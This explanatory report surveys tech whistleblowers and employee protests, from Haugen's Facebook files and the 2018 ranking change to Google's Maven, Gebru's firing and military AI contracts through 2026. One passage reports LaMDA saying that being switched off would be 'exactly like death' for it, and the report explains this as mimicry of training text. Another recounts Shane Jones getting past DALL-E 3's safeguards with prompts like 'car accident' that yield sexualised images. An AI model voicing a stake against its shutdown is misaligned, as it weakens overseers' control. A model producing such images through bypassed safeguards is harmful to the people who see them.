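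Haugen had hoped to stay anonymous. Her lawyers thought this was unrealistic, because once the *Journal* asked Facebook for comment, the company could check who had opened the documents and would then choose how to introduce her to the public. In August she decided to introduce herself, and she appeared on *60 Minutes* on 3 October. According to the transcript in CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she told the interviewer that "no one at Facebook is malevolent", but that the company earned more when people saw more posts, and anger kept them looking. She also accused it of switching off election safeguards after the vote. Facebook replied that it had adjusted them as the risks changed and had kept some in place for months.

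Two days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee. In her written *Statement of Frances Haugen* (Haugen, 2021), she asked Congress to open Facebook's data to researchers independent of the company. She compared Facebook's regulators to a transport department that has to judge cars by watching them drive past, without crash-testing them. The hearing's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had sued tobacco companies as Connecticut's attorney general. He compared her documents to the files that had exposed those companies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023).

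Facebook attacked Haugen's standing as a witness. Its spokeswoman Lena Pietsch said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody, had never attended a decision meeting with top executives, and had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question, according to Fox Business' *Facebook fires back after whistleblower claims*. That is a reasonable objection to her account of why executives made their choices, but it weakens the documents much less, because they were written by people who did work on those subjects.

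On a 7 October call, Haugen offered redacted copies of the documents to a group that grew to include 17 other US news outlets, with a parallel group in Europe. Horwitz and his editors left the call before it ended. Deccan Herald's *Inside the big Facebook leak* reports that she thought the *Journal* could have published more, especially about countries where most people do not speak English. The newsrooms agreed on a publication date, but *The New York Times* and NBC News published early. Facebook's allies pointed to the public relations firm that managed the release, whose founder had worked for Barack Obama. Horwitz said there was "zero evidence" that any other entity was behind Haugen.

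### The 2018 ranking change

Haugen traced many of Facebook's problems to a change in its News Feed, the list of posts people see when they open the app. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's wellbeing, and he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook.

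*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that employees also discussed a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Facebook built the first version in just over a month. Its researchers asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and combined the answers with experiments on what encouraged people to post. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, gives the points that each interaction earned at the start:

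- 1 for a like
- 5 for a reaction emoji, or for a reshare with no added text
- 15 for a reply to an event invitation (Hagey and Horwitz give 30)
- 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A stranger's five-word comment therefore earned 9 points, whether it was an insult or a compliment, and a stranger's like earned 0.3.

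The company arranged the feed to encourage as many of these points as possible. One component, "downstream MSI", boosted a post if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

The change slowed the decline in comments, and it mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. It is less clear whether time on the platform fell. Hagey and Horwitz say it did, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz cites a November 2019 note recording that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. The two accounts may rely on different measures.

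Complaints began within a year. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that divisive posts were doing best, and cited one about white people that had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and then found the same pattern at 13 other publishers. Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers that they now had to attack their opponents to reach anyone. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

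This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, the Polish figure was a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and negative comments might attract clicks under any ranking system. Facebook's experiments are more persuasive. In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

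Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Later that year, Facebook cut the value of an "angry" reaction to zero. The staff who proposed this had discussed with the communications department whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable".

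The memos are strong evidence that Facebook's own researchers thought the ranking change rewarded anger, and that Zuckerberg limited how much engagement he would give up to fix it. They cannot show how much the change affected anyone's politics. When Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told the *Journal*, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," he was rejecting a larger claim than the memos support.

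### Facebook's reply about selection

Facebook mostly did not dispute the quotations. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), the company's head of global affairs accused the newspaper of "cherry-picking" from the leaked material and inventing bad motives. He denied that the company ignored inconvenient findings, and argued that some of its researchers' ideas would have done more harm than good. He added that a company that never looked for problems would be more worrying than one that did. *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple* (Vanian, 2021) reported that Zuckerberg went further on a call with investors, describing "a coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents".

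Clegg was right that the documents were a selection, since Haugen chose what to photograph and the *Journal* chose what to print. Employees also write memos to win support for their own projects, and the files may include a proposal without the reasons it was rejected. Some of the documents record disagreement. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author noted that people use Facebook less when it shows posts in chronological order, but argued that ranking also weakens friendships. Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

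But Facebook held the complete files and could have published any missing context. It released two studies before a Senate hearing in late September. The charge of cherry-picking also fits the Stepanov memo poorly, because she was recording the chief executive's answer to a proposal. Cameron and colleagues have since helped the public check the selection by publishing dozens of the documents, which they reviewed and redacted with help from independent experts.

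Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, never took legal action against Haugen, according to AIWI's *Frances Haugen*. *'We have a $1tn company acting desperate'* (Cadwalladr, 2026) reports that Aaron Sorkin based the film *The Social Reckoning* on her disclosures. In *Frances Haugen* (Pascual, 2026), she says "we are worse off today" than when she leaked the documents, and she expects the next big legal fight to concern AI companions for children. In October 2026 she called helping whistleblowers the best hope of restraining AI, according to KUAR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026).

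### Cambridge Analytica and fake accounts

Christopher Wylie, a data consultant who never worked for Facebook, had helped set up Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. In March 2018 he gave *The Observer* and *The New York Times* contracts, invoices and emails about the consultancy's use of Facebook data. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic, had paid people to take a personality quiz through an app. About 270,000 did, and the app also collected information about their friends, as Facebook's rules then allowed. Facebook estimated that Kogan passed data about as many as 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica.

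The papers could prove that the data had changed hands, and roughly when, but not the more frightening part of Wylie's story, that psychological profiles built from the data had changed any votes. Wylie was also outside Facebook, so he had limited evidence of what its executives knew.

Facebook suspended Wylie's account. It said that nobody had broken into its systems and that Kogan had violated its policies by passing the data on. Under questioning from Blumenthal, Zuckerberg admitted that the terms of service let Kogan sell such data, according to The New York Review of Books. Zuckerberg apologised, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law.

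Sophie Zhang was a data scientist at Facebook who looked for fake engagement. On her last day in September 2020, she posted a 6,600-word memo to colleagues that accused the company of letting governments deceive their own citizens. Her main discovery was a loophole that let one person pose as many. Facebook allowed each person only one profile but any number of Pages, which are meant for businesses and public figures, and a Page could like and comment much as a person could.

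In Honduras, someone who ran the president's Page also controlled hundreds of fake Pages that applauded his posts. In Azerbaijan, people linked to the ruling party used thousands of fake Pages to harass journalists and the opposition. Zhang reported both operations, but Facebook took almost a year to act on the one in Honduras and more than a year to act on the one in Azerbaijan. She later gave documents to *The Guardian*, which published them in April 2021. *A tale of two Facebook leaks* (Soni, 2021) points out that this was months before Haugen became far better known than Zhang.

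Zhang had done the investigations herself, so Facebook could not say that she had only read other people's work, as it said of Haugen. Her records could show what she found, whom she told and how long they waited. The records were weaker evidence of how common such manipulation was worldwide, because she had found many of the cases in her spare time. Facebook replied that it "fundamentally" disagreed with her account of its priorities and that it had already taken down more than 100 deceptive networks. In October 2021 she repeated her account to a committee of the British Parliament.

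### Research on teenagers and children

Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's user safety engineering until 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, after his teenage daughter told him she was receiving sexual advances on the app. In 2021 he helped design a survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. It asked roughly 238,000 Instagram users whether particular things had happened to them in the past seven days, a period chosen to limit how far back they had to remember.

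Among users under 16, 26% said they had seen hostility towards someone because of their race, religion or identity. About 13% had received unwanted sexual advances, and more than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts.

Béjar emailed these concerns to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified. He took them to the *Journal* and the Senate in November 2023. His email is good evidence that he told the company's leaders, and the survey is good evidence that unpleasant experiences were common. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as an unwanted advance, and people who had had a bad week may have been more likely to answer. Instagram also had only the ages that users gave it.

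Meta said that surveys of users' perceptions and counts of rule-breaking posts measure different things, that it acts on both, and that it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families. The two measures do differ, as Béjar had also argued. A man can harass a girl with messages that break no written rule, so a count of violations will miss them. In September 2025, Béjar and several academics and campaign groups published tests of 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and judged almost two-thirds of them ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading.

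In the same month, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told another Senate subcommittee about research into children's use of the company's virtual reality headsets. Sattizahn was one of a group of current and former employees who had given Congress internal documents. He described an interview with a family in Germany. The mother said she did not let her sons talk to strangers in virtual reality, and her teenage son then said that adults had repeatedly propositioned his brother, who was under ten. According to Sattizahn, a manager had the recording and written notes of the teenager's account deleted.

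Savage said that Meta discouraged her from finding out how many children under 13 were using the headsets, because the company would then have had to do something about them. If both accounts are right, the most important evidence either no longer exists or was never collected. Surviving documents can show what lawyers and managers told researchers to avoid, but not how many children adults have approached.

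Meta said the accusers had combined a few examples to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division since 2022 on social issues, including young people's safety. It also said that if staff deleted material about a child under 13, they did so to comply with privacy law. That is possible, since US law restricts collecting young children's data without a parent's consent, but it would not explain why researchers could not keep an anonymous note of what the boy had said.

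### A memoir and a lawsuit

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, helped Facebook deal with governments until it dismissed her in 2017. In her memoir, *Careless People*, published in March 2025, she portrays Zuckerberg as aloof and controlling, and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, as vain and manipulative. She also accuses Joel Kaplan, a senior policy executive, of inappropriate behaviour towards her. She says Facebook developed censorship tools in the hope of entering China, and told advertisers that it could identify teenagers who felt worthless.

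Unlike Haugen, she was in the room for many of these scenes, but readers often have only her memory of what people said. Her claims about China are easier to check, and she supported them with documents in a complaint to the SEC. Meta called the book a mixture of old claims and false accusations. It said that it had dismissed her for poor performance and "toxic behavior", that an investigation had cleared Kaplan, and that its past interest in China was no secret. It obtained an order that stopped her from promoting the book but did not remove it from shops.

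The Irish Times' *'It's time to move on'* (2025) raised a different objection, that Wynn-Williams blames a few people for ruining a promising company and ignores an industry that rewards companies for putting such people in charge. Haugen, by contrast, had blamed incentives from the start. Wynn-Williams's focus on individuals may come partly from the memoir genre. *Whistleblower memoirs* (Knorr et al., 2024) found that data consultants who became whistleblowers told stories of enchantment, delusion and awakening.

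Attaullah Baig, who describes himself as WhatsApp's former head of security, sued Meta in September 2025. He says he learned from tests he ran after joining in 2021 that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, including contact details, profile photos and internet addresses, and could have copied it without leaving a trace. He also says attackers were taking over more than 100,000 accounts a day and managers rejected his proposed fixes. He argues that these failures violated the privacy order Facebook accepted in its 2019 settlement with the FTC.

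Baig's claims are unusually easy to prove or disprove, because an auditor with access to WhatsApp's systems could check nearly all of them. A lawsuit can force both sides to produce records, but the complaint that starts it contains only allegations. WhatsApp said that Baig had been a more junior manager than he implied, and that he was making "distorted claims" after losing his job for poor performance. It also noted that the US Labor Department's workplace safety agency had dismissed his earlier retaliation complaint.

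### Are digital products harder to see into?

In *Big Tech whistleblowing*, Olesen (2026) argues that disclosure in the technology industry differs from disclosure in the oil, drug or tobacco industries because digital products are opaque and intangible and affect how a democracy communicates. In his view, the public therefore depends more on insiders, but unclear legal definitions of wrongdoing make it harder for those insiders to change anything. He bases this mainly on a reading of Haugen's autobiography.

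Haugen made a similar comparison when she told the Senate that independent scientists could test filtered cigarettes and disprove the claim that they were safer, but nobody outside Facebook could test how it personalised a feed. The 2018 ranking change supports her claim, because each user saw a different feed and outsiders could not see the points used to rank posts. Facebook also kept altering the formula. The 2018 News Feed no longer exists, so nobody can test it now the way a chemist can still analyse a cigarette made in 1990. In Zhang's case, too, anyone could see the likes on the Honduran president's posts, but only Facebook could see who was behind them.

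Other cases fit Olesen's distinction less well. Anyone can ask teenagers what happened to them on Instagram last week, although few could ask 238,000 of them, and Béjar's later tests of its safety features needed only ordinary accounts. A bank employee might have made Baig's complaint about who could open a database. Other industries keep secrets too. Drug companies hold the data from their own trials, and Jeffrey Wigand had to explain what his employer did to nicotine even though millions of people were buying its cigarettes. The distinction is most convincing for ranking and recommendation, but a technology company is probably no more opaque than a tobacco company about what its executives knew.

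His point about the law holds better for some cases than for others. No US statute barred Facebook from counting a furious comment as 30 points when it ranked posts, so Haugen's lawyers had to recast a complaint about harm to society as one about harm to investors. Baig, by contrast, could cite an existing privacy order.

Olesen calls the problem a "paradox of visibility" because the public needs insiders to learn what happens inside these companies, but the companies have the power to limit what insiders can achieve. In *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, legal scholar Bloch-Wehba (2024) similarly argues that leaks have become a main source of information for legislators, but that they are selective and companies can choose whether and how to respond.

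A company can respond to a leak by limiting what the next insider can find. A former employee told The Washington Post that Facebook had begun to restrict access to internal documents by late October 2021. The papers that Sattizahn's group gave Congress include advice from company lawyers in the weeks after Haugen's testimony. The lawyers suggested that researchers handle sensitive studies through the legal department, where attorney-client privilege might keep them confidential, and avoid writing that anything was "illegal".

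## Employees who objected from inside Google and Microsoft

Haugen had given up on changing Facebook from inside by the time she contacted a reporter. Three years earlier, thousands of Google employees had gotten the company to change its policy while they still worked there. In Hirschman's terms, they used voice, and managers knew that some might also exit.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Google joined it in 2017, and few employees knew. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) recounts that some of those who knew leaked the news to the media, and that the open letter came after the first press reports.

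Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, drafted the letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The signatories asked him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They rejected the idea that the Pentagon alone was responsible for how it used the software, writing, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." More than 3,000 employees had signed by early April 2018, and the total later passed 4,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

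Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the contract at a company meeting, and Google described the work as "non-offensive". A spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain. But software that finds people in drone footage can also help someone choose a target, so the explanation did little to answer the objection. About a dozen employees resigned in May, according to the Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. Outside academics, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, published a letter supporting the protesters.

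On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later the company published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violates international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

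The protesters got less than they had asked for. Google let the contract expire instead of cancelling it, and the principles still allowed other military work, as casilli.fr's *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its* (2018) noted. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

### Dragonfly

In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that a group at Google was building a search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. The app would hide results on subjects the Chinese government censors, such as human rights and peaceful protest. About 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. They wanted ethics reviews that included ordinary employees. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes two anonymous employees who circulated the letter and called fighting one project after another "unsustainable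 ethics whack-a-mole".

Jack Poulson, a research scientist who worked on the accuracy of Google's search, asked his managers about Dragonfly and then resigned at the end of August. He objected to the censorship and feared that storing users' data in China would expose dissidents to the police. In September he wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee. His resignation added a named scientist to the project's critics, though he had not worked on it and most of what he knew came from leaks and arguments inside the company.

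Pichai defended the project by saying that Google ought to explore what it could offer in so large a country, and that internal tests suggested it could answer more than 99% of queries. A censor needs to block only a small share of searches to keep people from reading about a massacre, so that figure does little to address the queries that worried Poulson.

In December The Intercept reported that Google's own privacy staff had objected to the team's use of data from a Chinese website, and that losing this data had effectively stopped the work. Google told the Senate in July 2019 that it had terminated the project. AIWI lists this as the outcome of Poulson's case, but members of Congress and the US vice president had also told Google to stop.

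### The walkout

On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out of Google offices around the world. A week earlier *The New York Times* had reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, $90 million when he left after an accusation of sexual misconduct that the company considered credible. Rubin denied the accusation. Seven organisers, including Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, published five demands.

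| Demand | Google's response |
|---|---|
| End forced arbitration, which sends complaints to a private hearing instead of a court, for harassment and discrimination | Made it optional for sexual harassment and assault claims within a week, and ended it for all employee disputes in March 2019 |
| End inequality in pay and opportunity | Restated a general goal on diversity |
| Publish a report on sexual harassment at the company | Promised staff more detail about investigations and their outcomes |
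| Create a safe, anonymous way to report misconduct | Promised a single reporting site with live support |
| Have the chief diversity officer report to the chief executive, and put an employee on the board | Did neither |

The change to arbitration was a real concession that somewhat reduced Google's control over what the public would learn about future complaints. The company made no concession on the board seat, which would have let employees influence decisions without organising a protest each time.

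In April 2019 Stapleton and Whittaker told colleagues that they had suffered retaliation. Stapleton said managers had told her that she would lose half the people who reported to her, and later that she should take medical leave, although she was not ill. After she hired a lawyer, Google investigated and reversed the demotion. Whittaker said Google had told her she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at the AI Now Institute, which she had co-founded. Google denied retaliating against either of them and said it reassigns people all the time. Stapleton left in June and Whittaker in July, by which time four of the seven organisers had gone.

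Outsiders can't easily judge a single reassignment, because a manager can usually give an ordinary reason for it. Two such cases among seven organisers within six months look more suspicious, but they don't prove what any manager intended.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" with the linguist Emily Bender and others. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Companies had found that bigger models trained on more text did better, and the paper examined the downsides of that growth and who bore them.

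They began with energy use. A single training run of one common model took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States. A far more energy-intensive procedure, in which software tries out many designs for a model, emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That figure is the source of the often repeated comparison with the lifetime emissions of five cars, though Qiang's *Whistleblowing Stochastic Parrots* attributes those emissions to training a single model. The researchers added that the people likely to suffer most from climate change, in places such as the Maldives, were among the least likely to benefit from software that worked best in English.

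"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a huge collection of text is not necessarily a diverse one. One well-known model had learned from pages that Reddit users linked to, and surveys suggested that about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men and a similar share were under 30. Developers often threw out pages containing words from a list of obscenities, which also removed pages where gay and transgender people wrote about themselves. A model also keeps the attitudes in its training text after society's attitudes have changed. The paper argued that nobody could check for such problems in a collection too large to document, and recommended that developers use only as much text as they could carefully choose and describe.

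"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" took its title from its description of a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they go together, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because that is how people understand each other. The paper warned that people would therefore trust fluent text that nobody had vouched for, and that extremists could produce it in bulk. It cited a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". It also raised the concern that the race to build larger models was drawing researchers away from systems that might understand language.

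Much of the paper surveyed published work, and Google objected mostly that the survey was incomplete. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and reducing bias. He also said that it was submitted for internal review a day before the conference's deadline, and that reviewers needed two weeks.

The first objection was reasonable, but adding a few paragraphs is usually enough to answer an objection like that. Google instead told Gebru and her coauthors to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. According to Gebru, whose account Qiang retells, her manager was allowed only to read the criticisms aloud to her. She recalled vague complaints that the paper treated its subjects "too casually" and cast new technology in a bad light. Colleagues disputed the second objection, saying that nearly half of Google's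 papers entered the review system a day or less before their deadlines. The conference's own reviewers accepted the paper, and it was published in March 2021.

### How Gebru and Mitchell left

Gebru replied to the order with two emails. In one, she offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and agreed to a more open process. Otherwise, she would leave after making arrangements for her team. She sent the other to an internal mailing list for women in the research group. Qiang recounts that in it she wrote that Google was "silencing marginalized voices" and that its diversity work achieved nothing.

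On 2 December 2020, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately. Gebru said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Gebru said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, but she had not left or named a date. Kacholia also cited Gebru's email to the mailing list as a reason for acting at once, calling it inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google would not have needed that reason if it were only accepting a resignation, so Gebru's account that she was fired seems closer to what happened.

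More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, but he did not say the decision was wrong. Mitchell used an automated script to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and Google locked her account in January 2021. It dismissed her on 19 February for moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. That day, Dean announced the results of an internal inquiry, including new procedures for sensitive departures and a link between senior executives' pay and diversity goals. Google did not offer either woman her job back.

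### Blake Lemoine and Shane Jones

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, for hateful or discriminatory language in late 2021. He came to believe that it was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. In April 2022 he sent executives a document with excerpts from his conversations with it. The excerpts included statements by LaMDA that it felt joy and loneliness and that being switched off would be "exactly like death" for it, as well as a fable it had made up and a discussion of *Les Misérables*.

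Google said its ethicists and engineers had reviewed engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that its LaMDA chatbot was sentient and found that the evidence did not support it. Lemoine went to *The Washington Post* and to congressional staff, and tried to find the chatbot a lawyer. Google put him on paid leave, then dismissed him in July 2022 for breaking its confidentiality rules.

Most researchers rejected Lemoine's evidence because they would expect the same transcripts whether or not LaMDA felt anything. Its developers had trained it on human writing, which includes many descriptions of joy, loneliness and fear of death, and had then adjusted it to give sensible and interesting replies. Lemoine also asked leading questions. For example, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asked if that was true. LaMDA's answers included at least one false claim,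 that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family. Lemoine had also edited the text and combined several sessions. He said he based his conclusion on his religious beliefs, not on a scientific test.

None of this proves that a machine could never have feelings. The philosopher David Chalmers takes the possibility seriously, but he put the chance that the language models of 2022 were conscious below 10%. Mitchell read a version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program, not a person. She and Gebru pointed out that their paper had warned about people seeing a mind behind fluent text.

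In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. He found that he could get around the safeguards in DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model it used. Microsoft told him to report this to OpenAI. When OpenAI did not reply, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, but took it down after Microsoft's lawyers told him to.

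Jones then wrote to US senators and, in March 2024, to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He said the prompt "car accident" could produce sexualised images of women, and "pro-choice" could produce images of demons menacing babies. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop rating the app as suitable for everyone. Microsoft said it had proper internal channels for such concerns. Within days of the press coverage, it blocked several of the prompts, but it did not withdraw the product. In March 2026, AIWI still listed him as working for Microsoft.

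The two men probably fared differently partly because of their evidence. Anyone with a free account could try Jones's prompts, so firing him would have drawn attention to a fault that Microsoft could simply fix. No test could settle Lemoine's claim, and he had published conversations with an unreleased product. Jones had also backed down when the lawyers asked him to, and he complained only about what he had seen. But these are single cases at different companies, and another employee who copied Jones's approach might not be as lucky.

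### Where the leverage came from

Belfield argues that AI researchers' coherent culture and high bargaining power were both crucial to the successes of these years. Their shared culture helped them agree on what to oppose. Bargaining power depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree. AI specialists were so scarce at the time that even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, had advised researchers to "vote with their feet". A dozen resignations over Maven therefore mattered mainly as a sign that many more might follow.

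So many employees objected that the threat was believable and punishing anyone was awkward. Publicity added to the pressure, since Google sells to the public and recruits from universities. Belfield also draws on research finding that expert groups have more influence early in a decision, before the terms of the debate are set. Google could drop Maven by letting the contract expire, and it had not launched Dragonfly. Maven was also cheap to give up. Greene had told staff it was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year.

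In February 2019 dozens of Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Their skills were as scarce as those of Google's staff, and the press covered their protest widely. But far fewer of them protested, and Microsoft had signed the contract the previous November. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, refused to cancel it, saying that the company would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. In Gebru's case, too, thousands of people protested only after Google had made its decision.

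### Military work since 2018

Google's position has largely reversed. In 2021 it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google says the work does not involve highly sensitive or classified military tasks. In April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in protest. The company dismissed 50 people, by the organisers' count, and said they had disrupted colleagues' work. In February 2025 it removed the pledge against weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis and another executive wrote that democracies should win the international competition to lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

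In April 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Google's Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Their main argument was that classified networks have no connection to the outside, so Google could not see what the military did with its models, and "trust us" would be the only protection.

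That was how The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* summed up the letter.

Google signed anyway, within about a day, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It describes the models as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but lawyers said this wording does not bind the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). One of them, Charlie Bullock, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses.

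Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal through internal channels. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying Jeff Dean over lunch, messaging the chief executive, and drafting a framework of limits and oversight that he says nobody at Google evaluated. Turner anticipates the objection that the Pentagon might have rejected such a framework anyway.

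The protest was smaller than the one against Maven in 2018. The letter eventually drew around 1,000 signatures, roughly 0.5% of the workforce, compared with about four times as many in 2018, which was nearly 5% of the workforce then. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists employees had used to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had never heard of the deal.

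Refusing had also become riskier. Google gave up one small contract in 2018, but in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for rejecting similar terms, and most of Google's other rivals had accepted them. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) lists Google among eight companies in the agreements the Pentagon announced on 1 May.

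Some employees then resigned, but the contract did not change. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director left in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, left in October. She had asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. In *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she said that moderators deleted articles she shared internally if they contained the word "genocide". Google has since told its UK staff that it will not enforce a lifetime ban on criticism against people who leave, but this does not limit its military work.

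Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, resigned the same month. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of BBC interviews, reports his view that Google seems unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of Google's AI and knows little about them. Google replied that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process and that employees can raise concerns safely.

Microsoft's employees had slightly more success in 2025. Activists demanded that the company end its work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft dismissed several of them after they interrupted events and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. In August *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off some of the unit's services, though most of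 the company's Israeli contracts continued. Smith credited the reporting. The protesters had kept the subject in the news, but leaked evidence of a specific breach of Microsoft's terms probably influenced the decision more.

### The union at Google DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's London staff are now trying to replace one-off letters with a permanent organisation. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Their demands include ending the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries and restoring the pledge on weapons. Computer Weekly reported that 98% had voted in favour, but only CWU members at DeepMind voted. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the UK's conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

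The talks went badly. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, as Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported. Google said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union as well as those who opposed one.

These employees still have bargaining power because their skills are scarce. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind has not laid anyone off for years and worries about losing researchers. The organisers want to use that power before the company can claim that AI does their work. They also want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Management argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as pay, hours and holidays. British law largely supports this, because an employer has to discuss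 only those three subjects with a union that wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee. Even if the staff won their ballot, they could still have no legal right to bargain over the Pentagon contract. However, a recognised union could organise a strike over pay far more easily than people who had only signed an open letter.

Other employees have made a narrower demand. In November 2026, more than 500 Google workers petitioned the company to let schools turn off its AI features without losing access to Search (Young, 2026, *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule*). Google could do this by changing its settings.

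## Resignations and open letters at AI companies

The protesters at Google and Microsoft mostly objected to a particular customer or contract. Many of the people who have left frontier AI companies since 2020 objected more broadly that their employers were building the technology too fast or with too little care.

Unlike most of the social media cases, these warnings mainly concern harm that has not happened yet, and few of the researchers who fear human extinction have presented any documents.

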